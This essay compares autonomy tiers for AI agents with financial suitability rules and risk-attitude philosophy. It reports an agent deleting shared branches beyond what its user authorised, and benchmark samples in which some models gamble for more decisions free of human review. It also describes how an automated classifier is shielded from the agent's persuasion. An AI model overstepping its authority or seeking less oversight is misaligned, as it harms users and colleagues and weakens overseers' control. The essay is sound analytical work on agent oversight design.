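# User-chosen autonomy tiers for AI agents and the lessons of financial suitability rules

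## What autonomy tiers and suitability rules are

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands, sending messages or making purchases, as well as answering questions. The company that supplies the agent, its provider, usually offers a menu of autonomy tiers, which set how much the agent may do without asking its user. On a cautious tier, the agent issues a permission prompt, a request for the user to approve one action, before nearly everything it does, while on the loosest tier it issues almost none. A user who doesn't choose a tier gets the default, which the provider picked.

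Financial firms have offered similar menus for decades. They sort customers into categories such as conservative, moderate and aggressive, and match each category to a different mix of investments. In many countries, the law holds a firm that gives advice responsible for whether the investments suit the customer. Autonomy menus for AI agents are much newer, so the financial record is an obvious place to look for what can go wrong with them.

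### A request to tidy a repository

Suppose a programmer keeps a project in a git repository, which stores the project's files and their history of changes. The repository has dozens of branches, which are parallel versions of the project used for trying things out. Some exist only on the programmer's machine, while others are on a shared server, where colleagues may still be using them. The programmer tells an agent to "clean up old branches" and goes to lunch.

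Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes what happened next in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in a case adapted from its internal incident log. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies. No attacker was involved. The agent was doing its assigned task, but went further than the user had clearly authorised.

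A permission prompt would have shown the user the delete command before it ran. But a tier that guarantees that prompt also produces prompts for many harmless commands, and it leaves the agent idle until the user returns. People who have never written code face the same problem with email. An agent told to clear out old mail may archive newsletters all morning and then delete the only copy of a contract, or answer a client in the user's name. In both cases the user has to set the tier before the work starts, without knowing which of the agent's actions will be the bad one.

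### The settings in late 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has six permission modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out. The outcome of the branch deletion depends on which one is active:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | The deletion on the shared server |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | The user gets a prompt |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing files, and common file commands (copy, move, delete) inside the project folder | The user gets a prompt |
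| Plan | Reading, plus exploratory commands that an automated reviewer approves; edits normally wait until the user accepts a plan | The reviewer should block it |
| Auto | Everything that passes the automated checks | The reviewer should block it |
| Don't ask | Only tools that the user approved beforehand | Claude Code refuses it, unless the user approved such commands earlier |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no reviewer | The deletion goes ahead |

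Anthropic recommends the last mode only inside isolated containers or virtual machines, which limit what a mistake can affect. A user's explicit rule against a tool applies in every mode. Even in the last mode, a command to erase the whole disk or the home folder triggers a prompt, although users can now turn that prompt off too.

In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. File edits inside the project skip the classifier, since the user can inspect them later in the project's history. Most shell commands, web requests and actions outside the project go through it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic strips out the agent's commentary so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user.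 After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

Auto mode is also where most users now start. Until the summer of 2026, new sessions started in Manual. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In current versions, according to Anthropic, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or an organisation has set a different default. Runs launched by a script still start in Manual. Because nobody is there to answer a prompt, Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or program has approved it.

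OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, rests on two separate controls, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes. The sandbox is a technical barrier that fixes what the agent can reach: which files it can write to, and whether it can use the network. The approval policy fixes when it must stop and ask. The menu that users see combines the two. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, describes three modes, which also govern ChatGPT when it works on a user's computer through the desktop app:

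- Ask for approval. Inside the current workspace the agent reads files, changes them and runs everyday commands on its own. It needs the user's permission to go online or to touch anything outside that workspace.
- Approve for me, which the settings call Auto-review. The boundary stays where it was, but an automated reviewer handles the requests to cross it.
- Full access. The agent can edit any file on the computer and run commands with network access, and it asks for nothing.

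Deleting a branch on a shared server requires the network, so the first mode would send the request to the user, the second would send it to the reviewer, and the third would allow it. The reviewer's decision depends on the level of risk. Low- and medium-risk actions can proceed where policy allows, high-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the policy denies critical actions outright.

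OpenAI and Anthropic start their users at different autonomy tiers. OpenAI advises people to begin with the Ask for approval mode for most tasks, and its desktop app hides the two looser modes until the user enables them in the settings. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* reports a bug in which Codex, while trying to define a temporary directory, deleted the home folder, where a Mac keeps its owner's personal files. OpenAI says the bug was a problem only on machines with Full access, the loosest mode, switched on.

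The coding assistant GitHub Copilot has a shorter menu of manual, assisted and allow all. GitHub (2026) made the assisted option generally available in October. It uses a language model to assess each permission request, approve the clearly safe ones and pass the rest to the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, a failed check usually blocks the action and the agent tries again. Similar-looking middle tiers can therefore interrupt users at quite different rates and leave them with different decisions to make.

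Agents for the general public have begun to offer the same sort of choice. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for Claude in Chrome, which operates a web browser for its user. In Manual, the agent asks for approval before it acts, either for a plan covering the whole task or for each action, depending on the version. In Auto, it checks each action for safety, blocks what it judges unsafe and pauses for the user when needed. In Skip, it does not pause and nothing checks its actions. In every mode, the guide prohibits purchases, financial trades, opening accounts and permanent deletions, including of emails. Some other steps, such as typing sensitive information into a website, need the user's explicit permission in every mode, which is slightly at odds with the description of Skip.

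Google took another approach with auto browse, a feature of Gemini in Chrome that can search for products, fill a shopping cart and book travel. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes an on/off switch and no tiers. Google decides when the agent should stop for the user. The agent is meant to ask for confirmation before it sends a message, submits a form or changes the user's data, and it may hand the task back for the final payment. Google warns that the agent might still complete a purchase without permission, and holds the user responsible for the result.

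For the inbox, the closest menu is ChatGPT's permission settings for connected accounts. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four options. "Always ask" requires approval even for reading. "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT look through the account but requires approval for any change. "Allow low-risk actions" permits minor changes, but riskier ones may need confirmation or be refused. "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts for supported actions. OpenAI says that sending an email, deleting a record or making a purchase may need extra review. The standard account-wide menu omits the fourth option, so users must grant it to one app or account at a time, where it is available.

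### How a financial firm sorts its customers

A customer who asks a firm for investment advice typically goes through a procedure like this one. The numbers are invented, but the steps are in their usual order.

1. The firm asks questions. One might be what the customer would do if her investments fell by a fifth in a year: sell everything, sell some, wait, or buy more.
2. It turns the answers into a score. Selling everything earns one point and buying more earns four, so ten such questions give a total between 10 and 40.
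3. It places the customer in a category, her risk profile. A total below 20 might mean conservative, 20 to 29 moderate, and 30 or more aggressive. A careful firm then adjusts the result for her finances and other circumstances.
4. It matches the profile to a portfolio. The conservative one holds mostly bonds and cash, the aggressive one nearly all shares, and the moderate one a mixture.
5. It reviews the match, perhaps once a year or after an event such as a divorce or a lost job.

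The questionnaire covers only part of what a firm has to know. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates investment advice in the UK, requires advisers to learn about a client's financial situation, objectives, attitude to risk, capacity for loss, and knowledge and experience of investing. The FCA's *Assessing suitability* uses "risk profile" to mean only the client's attitude to risk, whereas many firms use it for the category the client is finally placed in. For the fourth step, many firms build a few standard portfolios in advance, and the FCA tells them not to "shoehorn" individual clients into them.

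Four terms from this procedure matter for agents. Risk tolerance is how much risk a person is willing to take. A retired teacher who could watch her savings fall by a third without wanting to sell has a high tolerance. Risk tolerance is one part of what economists call risk attitude, which is how a decision-maker weighs a better average result against a worse possible one.

Capacity for loss is how much a person could lose without serious harm, regardless of how much she is willing to risk. If the same teacher pays her rent out of those savings, her capacity is low even though she is calm about falling markets.

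The suitability duty legally requires a financial firm to recommend only what fits the particular customer. An adviser would probably breach it by recommending a volatile share fund for a teacher's rent money, even if a risk questionnaire rated the teacher as an aggressive investor.

The narrower appropriateness test checks whether a customer who chooses a product without advice understands its risks, but not whether the product is a good idea for her. Before she trades a complicated derivative through an app, for instance, the app asks what she knows about such products and warns her if her answers suggest that she doesn't understand how much she could lose.

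### From portfolios to tiers

A menu of autonomy tiers looks much like a menu of investment portfolios. A customer who picks an aggressive portfolio accepts a larger possible loss for a better average return. Similarly, users can get hours of uninterrupted work from an agent by choosing a loose tier, in exchange for a larger chance of a deleted branch or a misdirected email. OpenAI uses the language of investing when it invites Codex users to configure the sandbox and approvals "based on your risk tolerance."

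The steps before the choice are mostly missing, though. Someone who opens one of these agent menus goes more or less directly to the fourth step of the financial procedure and picks the portfolio herself, based on a line or two of description. She is more like a customer trading through an app than one meeting with an adviser. Some parts of the earlier steps do appear. When Codex starts in a folder, it detects whether version control is recording changes there. If so, it recommends letting the agent edit files, and if not, it recommends read-only access. This is a rough check on capacity for loss, since a user with a recorded history can usually undo a bad edit. Claude Code asks some users who had set another starting mode whether they would like to change it to auto. That comes close to a recommendation, which in finance triggers the suitability duty.

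The financial menu has well-known faults. Questionnaires can mismeasure what people want, the firm and the customer can understand a label like "moderate" differently, and a firm that earns more from one category has a reason to steer people into it. Some of these faults plausibly carry over to a menu that sets an agent's autonomy, because they come from asking people to place themselves on a scale of risk. Others may depend on features of investing that agents lack. For example, a portfolio's losses fall mainly on the person who chose it, while the branches on the shared server belonged partly to the programmer's colleagues.

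## Deciding who sets the tier: the user, the provider or a rule

A provider has alternatives to letting users choose a tier. It could set one level of autonomy for everybody, roughly as Google does with auto browse. It could build an agent that studies each user and takes the risks that user would take. Or it could adopt a rule that determines, for each action, whether the agent must stop. Anyone who wants users to choose a tier therefore has to explain why the choice should be theirs.

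*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities with a grant from OpenAI, discusses this question at length. It begins with two diners, Nate and Kate, who both prefer restaurant A, which takes no reservations, to restaurant B, which does. Both value a dinner at A more than twice as highly as one at B, and both put their chance of getting a table at A at 50%. Nate goes to A, while Kate books B. They agree on the values and the odds, so their choices differ because of their attitudes to risk. An AI assistant that planned their evenings would have to know those attitudes too.

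The philosopher Lara Buchak has a formula for the difference. Suppose dinner at A is worth 10, dinner at B is worth 4, and going hungry is worth 0. Someone who maximises expected value multiplies 10 by 0.5, gets 5, and goes to A. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, lets people weight the better outcome by something other than its bare probability. With two possible outcomes, an option is worth:

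value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here p is the chance of the better outcome, and the risk function r is the weight this person gives that chance. For Nate, r(p) is p. If Kate's r(p) is p², then A is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 to her, and she prefers B. Buchak considers both Nate and Kate rational.

### The proxy and the tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to build an agent for such people. A proxy agent represents its user and copies her risk attitude, so it would try A for Nate and book B for Kate. It is comparable to a press representative or the executor of an estate. An off-the-shelf tool is only a means to good results. The developer fixes its risk attitude, or keeps it within narrow limits, and the user picks from a menu of tools, much as employees pick a fund for their retirement savings. The user can predict how a proxy will act because she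 knows herself, and she can use a tool's track record to predict how it will act.

They favor the tool, partly because good data on a single person's risk attitude is hard to get. They expect that sorting users into a few broad classes may work better than trying to learn each one's attitude. A newer experiment, *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), suggests that proxies are feasible but imprecise. People made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Agents that saw the earlier choices correctly predicted 74% of the later ones, and agents that saw the instructions predicted 71%, compared with about half for guessing. Either proxy would have gone against its user more than a quarter of the time, although some of those misses may come from people who would answer the same question differently on another day.

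Clatterbuck and colleagues had in mind a menu of tools that weigh risks differently, whereas today's autonomy tiers mostly change when the agent has to stop. A Codex user who switches from Ask for approval to Full access can keep the same model, with the same tendencies, under fewer restrictions.

Differences in risk attitude are hard to create in AI agents. *AlphaAgents* (2025) prompted stock-picking agents to be risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. The risk-averse agent recommended selling a share that the risk-neutral one recommended buying, but the risk-seeking agent's output was so close to the neutral one's that it was left out of the final evaluation. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that AI models cluster in a narrow band near the human average, while people range from extreme caution to great boldness. A menu of three tiers based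 on attitudes alone could easily offer only two distinct products. Tiers based on permissions do at least differ. With either kind of tier, someone has to decide how much risk the agent runs on the user's behalf, so the question of who should choose is the same.

### Seven degrees of developer influence

The proxy and the tool are the two poles of a longer list. Clatterbuck and colleagues set out seven arrangements, in which the developer has steadily more control:

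1. Pure deference. The agent tries to do whatever this user would do in each situation.
2. Deference with guardrails. The agent copies its user, but the developer rules out attitudes it judges unreasonable.
3. Partly calibrated defaults. The agent starts with the developer's attitude and moves some way towards the user's.
4. Demographic calibration. The agent adopts the attitude that is common in the user's section of the population.
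5. A menu. The developer fixes the attitude of several agents and the user picks one.
6. Adjustment by domain. The developer decides everything, but the agent is more careful in some contexts, for instance with large sums of money.
7. A single fixed profile. Everyone gets the same agent with the same attitude everywhere.

Claude Code and Codex offer menus of autonomy tiers, and Claude in Chrome combines a menu with guardrails, such as its ban on purchases. Google's auto browse comes closest to adjusting autonomy by domain.

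The list also includes more than one way to take users into account. Demographic calibration requires no questions, but it treats each person as typical of her group. In several studies, women are on average somewhat more risk-averse than men, but an agent that was therefore more cautious for every woman would be stereotyping its users, a concern that Clatterbuck and colleagues themselves raise. A menu lets each user state her own preference, though only by choosing among the broad options the provider has set.

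The case for letting users choose the autonomy tier rests on three partly true premises: people differ, the choice is theirs, and whoever chooses shares responsibility for the result.

### People differ

A single risk profile would be wrong for many people. In the lottery experiments that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse, 13% to 29% were risk-neutral and 6% to 15% sought risk.

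Risk attitudes matter most when a choice comes once and its worst outcome is much worse than the others. Buchak compares a coin flip that pays $10 or nothing with a sure $4. Reasonable people will disagree about a single offer, but over a hundred offers the coin beats the sure $400 about 97% of the time, and only someone with an extreme attitude to risk would refuse it.

Much of an agent's work, such as editing one file after another, resembles the hundred flips, and most mistakes are small and easy to fix. A provider could set a single policy for such actions based on average results, and few users would have grounds to object. Deleting branches on a shared server is more like the single flip. The premise therefore supports asking users about rare, serious and irreversible actions, but gives little support for asking how often they want to approve a file edit. People do differ in how much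 they mind being interrupted, which is a good reason to offer a choice, but this isn't a difference in risk attitude.

People are also more careful in some domains than in others. Someone who reaches the airport at the last minute may be very careful with her pension. A single tier for her code, inbox and bank card will probably be wrong for at least one of them.

### The choice is theirs

Even if people's attitudes to risk differ, an agent may not have to act on each person's own. In *Taking risks on behalf of another*, Thoma (2023) distinguishes three positions on choosing for someone else. On the permissive view, the chooser may use any rational risk attitude, including her own. On the required view, a particular attitude is correct whatever either party prefers. On the deferential view, the chooser must adopt the attitude of the person affected.

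Clatterbuck and colleagues test these views with a story about a financial adviser. Suppose you are cautious and learn that your adviser put your retirement savings into a bet that could have wiped them out. The bet paid off and left you with slightly more money than a safe investment would have. The question is whether you lost anything you value.

If people value their attitude to risk only as a means of getting what they want, you apparently lost nothing, because you wanted money and you have it. If they value it in itself, you did lose something, because you didn't want anyone to gamble with your savings. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that the first answer favours the permissive or the required view, and therefore the off-the-shelf tool, while the second favours deference and the proxy.

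The first half of that inference is too quick. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) holds that a risk function describes how people trade off what happens in bad scenarios against what happens in good ones as they pursue the things they value. It doesn't measure a separate value they place on risk. She also holds that no single trade-off is correct, and that we may choose for another person by that person's own attitude to risk when we know it. If no trade-off is best, an expert has no better one to impose. To override a user because her attitude is only a means, a provider would also have to show that she is making a mistake.

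Users sometimes choose a tier because of a mistaken belief. A saver who fears a poor retirement may take the safest option every time and end up with much less than she needs. In the same way, a user might choose a cautious tier because she overestimates how often the agent goes wrong, or a loose one because she wrongly believes that every deletion can be undone. In these cases the provider can correct the belief and still let her choose.

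Going further is paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choice, without her consent, for her own good. As Clatterbuck and colleagues point out, this is objectionable even if risk attitudes are only means, provided that people's control over their own plans matters in itself. But they don't think the objection is always decisive. They doubt, for example, that a responsible developer would offer an investment assistant so risk-seeking that it would spend all of a client's money on lottery tickets. Caution can be unreasonable too. Buchak describes a person who never drives because she might have an accident. Her preferences are consistent, but she gives up far too much for safety.

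Some limits on a menu of tiers protect people other than the user, though, so they aren't paternalistic. If a provider blocks the deletion of shared branches to protect a user's colleagues, the user can't object that she has a right to take her own risks.

The strength of the premise also depends on the job. Clatterbuck and colleagues think deference is most plausible when an agent represents its user, such as by writing emails and arranging meetings in her name. People will take the agent's conduct as hers, so it ought to be as bold or as careful as she is. When the agent sorts files in a folder, nobody judges her character by the result, and she mainly wants the job done well.

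### Choosing shares responsibility

The third premise is that a user who selects a risk profile accepts some responsibility for its risks. Clatterbuck and colleagues draw on the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that autonomous machines usually act together with certain people, so much of the question of responsibility depends on who is supervising. Nyholm contrasts two crashes from 2016. In one, the driver of a Tesla had instructions to supervise the car and could take over, so it could make sense to hold the driver accountable. In the other, Google's engineers monitored a self-driving car whose passenger had neither the duty nor the means to intervene, and at least part of the responsibility was Google's.

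By that standard, choosing a tier from a menu means little unless the user can also see what the agent is doing and stop it. The paper's main example is a crash in March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian while a test driver was supervising it. The driver had completed the route more than 70 times. She said she believed an automatic braking system was working, but Uber had disabled it. The car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. US safety investigators named the driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, but described such behaviour as typical of people who supervise automation. The head of their agency criticised Uber's safety culture, but prosecutors charged only the driver.

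Permission prompts can create the same arrangement on a small scale. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn developers against demanding approval at the last second to escape liability, because a user can't endorse a plan she has had no time to understand. Choosing a tier from a line or two of text has a similar weakness. The user doesn't know how often the option she agreed to goes wrong, or how badly. Her choice makes her partly responsible only if the provider told her what she was choosing, and even then the provider designed the options. Courts may divide liability differently.

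### When nobody knows what the user wants

Many users will never choose a tier, so the provider must choose for people whose risk attitudes it doesn't know. Under Buchak's Risk Principle, anyone choosing for another person should assume that the person has "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason", unless they know that the person's attitude is different, in which case they should use that attitude.

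In her example, a carpool driver discovers that the seatbelts in the back don't work. The driver would need everyone's permission to drive them anyway. She would not need permission to stop and fix the belts, and nobody could fault her for arriving late as a result, even if it turned out that all the passengers would rather have taken the risk.

An example with invented numbers shows what this would mean for a tier. An afternoon with the agent is worth 9 on the cautious tier, where the prompts take some time. On the loose tier it is worth 10 if all goes well and 0 if the agent wrecks the work. A user who maximises expected value should take the loose tier whenever the chance of wrecked work is below 10%. Buchak tentatively limits reasonable caution to giving the worse half of outcomes about five times the weight of the better half, which is roughly r(p) = p^2.5. A user at that limit would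 take the loose tier only if the chance were below about 4%. If wrecked work is worth −100 instead of 0, the two thresholds fall to about 0.9% and 0.4%.

A provider that followed the Risk Principle would start unknown users on the loose tier only if the failure rate were below the lower threshold. This rule is strict, but it doesn't require a prompt for every action. Buchak explicitly rejects considering only the worst case, which gives no weight to what people might gain.

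Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle ignores the harm of missed gains. If a financial planner is more cautious than her client, he is less likely to lose his savings but also less likely to make the large gains he was hoping for, so he has grounds for complaint. Giving losses more weight than missed gains is already risk-averse, so the principle assumes part of what it should prove. Buchak concedes much of this, writing that she doesn't know why the asymmetry exists, only that it fits the way people judge decisions made for others.

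For agents, the objection has some force. An overcautious tier delays every task a little, and a thousand tasks left idle over lunch may add up to more harm than one deleted branch. But whatever a user's attitude to risk, an overcautious tier is easier to correct. She will notice the excess prompts and can loosen the tier the same day, whereas she may notice that a tier is too loose only when something has been permanently lost. That is a reason to start users on a cautious tier, but not to keep them there. The Risk Principle isn't a reason to keep them there either, because it stops applying once the provider learns what the user wants, and the most direct way to learn that is to ask her.

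Buchak isn't sure that assuming an average attitude is justified, but she says her principle can accommodate it as long as facts about the group are good evidence about the particular person. A provider with years of records on similar users might meet that condition for routine work.

A default is also a decision for a whole group, whose members may differ in how much risk they accept. Clatterbuck and colleagues read Buchak as deferring to the group's most cautious reasonable member, but in the climate paper she stops short of that because it would give the bolder members no say. In the continuing debate, Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, replies to Buchak's step from choices for one person to principles for a society. In a talk in July, Buchak (2026) proposed a single framework for taking risks on other people's behalf, whether or not one knows their attitudes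 to risk.

### A rule for each action

*Admissibility Alignment* (2026) proposes a method that could work without a menu of tiers. At each step, a policy has the agent carry out the action, pass it to a human, or drop it. Passing it on or dropping it carries a fixed penalty for lost opportunity, but removes the risk of a catastrophe from acting alone. Two policies can have similar average results and very different worst ones, so the method compares the worst results too. Claude Code's classifier and Codex's automated reviewer already do something similar within a single tier.

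Such a rule is appealing because the agent stops before it deletes the shared branches and carries on through the hundredth file edit, without the user having to foresee either. But somebody must still decide how heavily to penalize interruptions and how bad a worst case to tolerate. Together, those two numbers amount to a risk attitude. If the provider sets them, it chooses that attitude for everyone. Letting users adjust them brings back the menu in a better form, because the user states how much risk she accepts and the rule determines which actions need a prompt.

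### What an informed menu discloses

Users can't make that decision well without figures, and neither can a provider that follows the Risk Principle. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce, as a model, a table from the US broker Charles Schwab that shows how three portfolios would have performed from 1970 to 2014. The last column below suggests the nearest equivalent for an agent and is not part of Schwab's table.

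| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive | Nearest figure for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares / bonds / cash | 30 / 50 / 20% | 60 / 30 / 10% | 80 / 15 / 5% | Which actions run without a prompt |
| Yearly return | 8.1% | 9.4% | 10.0% | Tasks finished and hours saved |
| Volatility (standard deviation) | 9.1% | 15.6% | 20.5% | How much those results vary |
| Maximum loss | 14.0% | 32.3% | 44.4% | Rate of irreversible mistakes, and the worst on record |

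A saver who moves from conservative to aggressive gains 1.9 percentage points of return a year and accepts a maximum loss about three times as large. The step from moderate to aggressive adds only 0.6 of those points but raises the maximum loss by 12.1 points. A saver could not work this out from the word "aggressive". The experts who built the menu also excluded portfolios made up entirely of shares or entirely of bonds.

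US rules similarly require operators of workplace retirement plans to show returns over one, five and ten years, next to a market index, in a format that makes the options easy to compare. For an AI travel assistant, Clatterbuck and colleagues propose showing the percentage of flights missed, the average time spent in airports and the spread of what users paid. Agent menus in late 2026 mostly include only the first of the table's four rows.

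The missing rows would be harder to fill in than Schwab's. Portfolio losses are measured in money, while an agent may lose a branch, a contract or a client's goodwill. Someone who invests without borrowing can lose no more than she put in, but an agent's worst case depends on what the user has connected to it, so the same tier can be harmless on one computer and ruinous on another. Providers also replace their models too often for anyone to build a ten-year record. They could still test every tier on the same realistic tasks, with traps such as the ambiguous request to clean up old branches, and publish how often each tier failed.

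*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) provides part of such a disclosure. The team, which includes Clatterbuck, offered nine AI models a choice between a sure payoff and a gamble with even odds, in settings that ranged from abstract tokens to a teachers' pension fund. Each model's profile records how cautious it is on average, how much the setting changes that, and how sharply it switches from the gamble to the sure payoff. Most of the leading models were close to risk-neutral, while Claude Opus 5 was clearly more cautious. Some models were more cautious when choosing for people. Kimi K3, for example, valued a gamble worth 10 tokens on average at about 7.8 when choosing for a human and at 9.6 when choosing for itself.

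One scenario asked the model to choose how many decisions in every 100 it could make without human review. It could accept a guaranteed number or gamble on a framework that would allow it either 80 or 10. In a published sample, Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14, although the gamble averaged 45, and gave as one reason that oversight catches its errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, offered a guaranteed 34, calculated the average and gambled.

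A profile like this would help someone choose between models, but it can't fill the last row of the table. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent. The answers also change with the stakes. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of a gamble's average value for certainty when that average was $10, and 24% when it was $10 million, so a user who tries an agent on small jobs may misjudge how it will handle large ones.

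## Defining what each tier changes

A provider can't measure how often a tier fails until it has defined what the tier permits, and a name such as "moderate" defines very little. Imagine two assistants that handle a user's email and shopping, each on its moderate tier. The first asks before every purchase, but it can read the whole mailbox, and the user can approve any amount. The second never asks about anything, but it can spend only $50 a week, and it can move messages to the bin but can't empty it. Someone who fears overspending and someone who wants to check every order could reasonably disagree about which assistant is more cautious.

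### Five controls under one name

A scale from conservative to aggressive mixes at least five controls:

- Asking: which actions trigger a permission prompt.
- Reach: which tools the agent can use, and which files, accounts and data it can open.
- Spending: how much money it can commit, per purchase and in total.
- Irreversible actions: whether it may do things that nobody can undo, such as sending a message or deleting the only copy of a file.
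- Risk attitude: which gambles it takes among the actions that the other four controls leave open.

A provider can loosen any of these while tightening the rest, as the second assistant shows.

Companies that assess their own agents sometimes use more detailed categories. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. These include autonomy, system reach, data sensitivity, reversibility and action authority, which ranges from read-only access to executing transactions. Others, such as how long the agent remembers things and by what routes data can leave, rarely appear on a consumer menu. ARC does not separately score how much the agent can spend or its attitude to risk.

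The framework then uses the twelve scores to assign the agent to one of three risk classes. A single 3 makes the agent high-risk, a single 2 makes it at least medium-risk, and only an agent with all 1s is low-risk. Liu and colleagues also calculate an average, but it can't change the class, which depends only on the worst score. Using the worst score makes sense for a company deciding which agents need an outside review, because a good score for data sensitivity shouldn't hide a bad one for reversibility. It is much less useful to someone choosing a tier, because an agent with one 3 gets the same label as an agent with twelve, and the user needs to know which scores are 3s.

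### Five levels of asking

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, focus on the first control. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and name five levels after the user's role in each. To show that the level is a design choice, they keep the model, tools, computer and user's request the same at every level. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

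| Level and user's role | How the work gets done | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and leads the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Direct everything |
| 2. Collaborator | The two share a plan; the agent reads reports while the user analyses data | Edit the plan and the agent's work, or take over |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and consults the user on direction | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, perhaps without being able to take over |
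| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle, such as a login, or a consequential action | Choose beforehand what needs approval, then approve or reject |
| 5. Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Read the activity log or press an emergency off-switch |

The levels cover when an agent asks the user, and touch on irreversible actions only because a level 4 agent seeks approval for consequential ones. Feng and colleagues deliberately leave out reach, an agent's capacity to act, which they call agency and treat separately. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. Liu and colleagues' rules would count this agent as high-risk, because working without real-time oversight scores a 3 on its own.

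The number of times an agent asks for approval doesn't determine its autonomy level. Claude Code's Manual mode gives the user the approver's role at level 4, because the agent does the planning and the user mostly says yes or no. It sounds much less autonomous than that because it asks before nearly everything. Plan mode may interrupt less, yet it comes closer to level 3 because the user can review the whole approach before any edits. A tier description therefore has to include what the user gets to decide when the agent stops, as well as how often it stops.

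### Which gambles a cautious agent takes

Risk-weighted expected utility, the formula that separated Nate from Kate, also describes an agent's risk attitude. Under this formula, a plan's value is the value of its worst outcome plus r(p) times the gap between its worst and best outcomes, where p is the chance of the best outcome. Suppose an agent has a weekend to move a shop's product list to a new system. It can transfer part of the list by a reliable method, which is worth 60, or attempt the whole list at once, which has a 0.8 chance of success and is worth 100 if it works and 0 if it fails.

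| Risk function | Weight given to a 0.8 chance | Value of the risky plan | Choice | Chance of success it would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p | 0.8 | 80 | Risky plan | Above 60% |
| r(p) = p² | 0.64 | 64 | Risky plan | Above 77% |
| r(p) = p³ | 0.512 | 51.2 | Safe plan | Above 84% |

The agent in the middle row is risk-averse but still takes the risky plan. Only the agent in the last row takes the safe one. So users who are told that an agent is "cautious" can't predict what it will do unless they also know how cautious it is and what the odds are.

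The last agent could also work through the entire weekend without consulting anyone. Its caution determines which plan it picks, but the formula doesn't require it to ask permission for that plan. A provider could also make the risk-neutral agent in the first row ask before every command, and either product could be labelled "conservative".

Average results don't reveal the difference between such agents. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two coin flips. One pays 10 or loses 1, and the other pays 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both average 4.5. For an agent with r(p) = p², the first is worth 1.75 and the second about −500,000.

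The other controls change different parts of the formula. If the provider makes the agent keep a backup, a failed transfer might be worth 40 instead of 0. The most cautious agent then values the risky plan at 40 + 0.512 × 60, or about 70.7, and takes it. If the user checks the plan first and that raises the chance of success to 0.9, the value is 72.9 before subtracting any loss from the interruption, and the agent again takes the risk. This is reasonable, but it means nobody can predict what an agent will do from its risk attitude alone.

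The formula also assumes that the agent knows the odds. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish disliking bad outcomes from disliking unknown probabilities, and an agent about to delete a branch rarely has a reliable estimate of the chance that somebody still needs it. The agent may also miscalculate, and the mistake can look like boldness. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), language models played companies racing to develop AI, where moving faster earned more but risked the final reward. Models that recalled the rules well could still be poor at tracking the state of the game and calculating expected payoffs.

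### Whether models have a risk attitude of their own

A provider selling bold and cautious tiers needs to know its model's default attitude to risk. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) tested 50 models, accessed in January 2025, on five tasks, repeating each task 100 times. In one, the model received $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much. Some models consistently bet everything, while others bet little or nothing. In three of the tasks, the team also multiplied the stakes by 10 and by 100. The models' original rankings explained between 45% and 95% of the variation in their rankings at the higher stakes.

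Betting tasks can't always separate a model that likes danger from one that fails to notice it. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* addresses this by having each model rate the danger before choosing an action in drone flying, hospital triage and investing. Five of the six models ranked roughly the same, from cautious to bold, in all three. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest at drone flying but the most conservative at the other two, so a buyer who had seen only its hospital triage would have badly misjudged how it flies drones.

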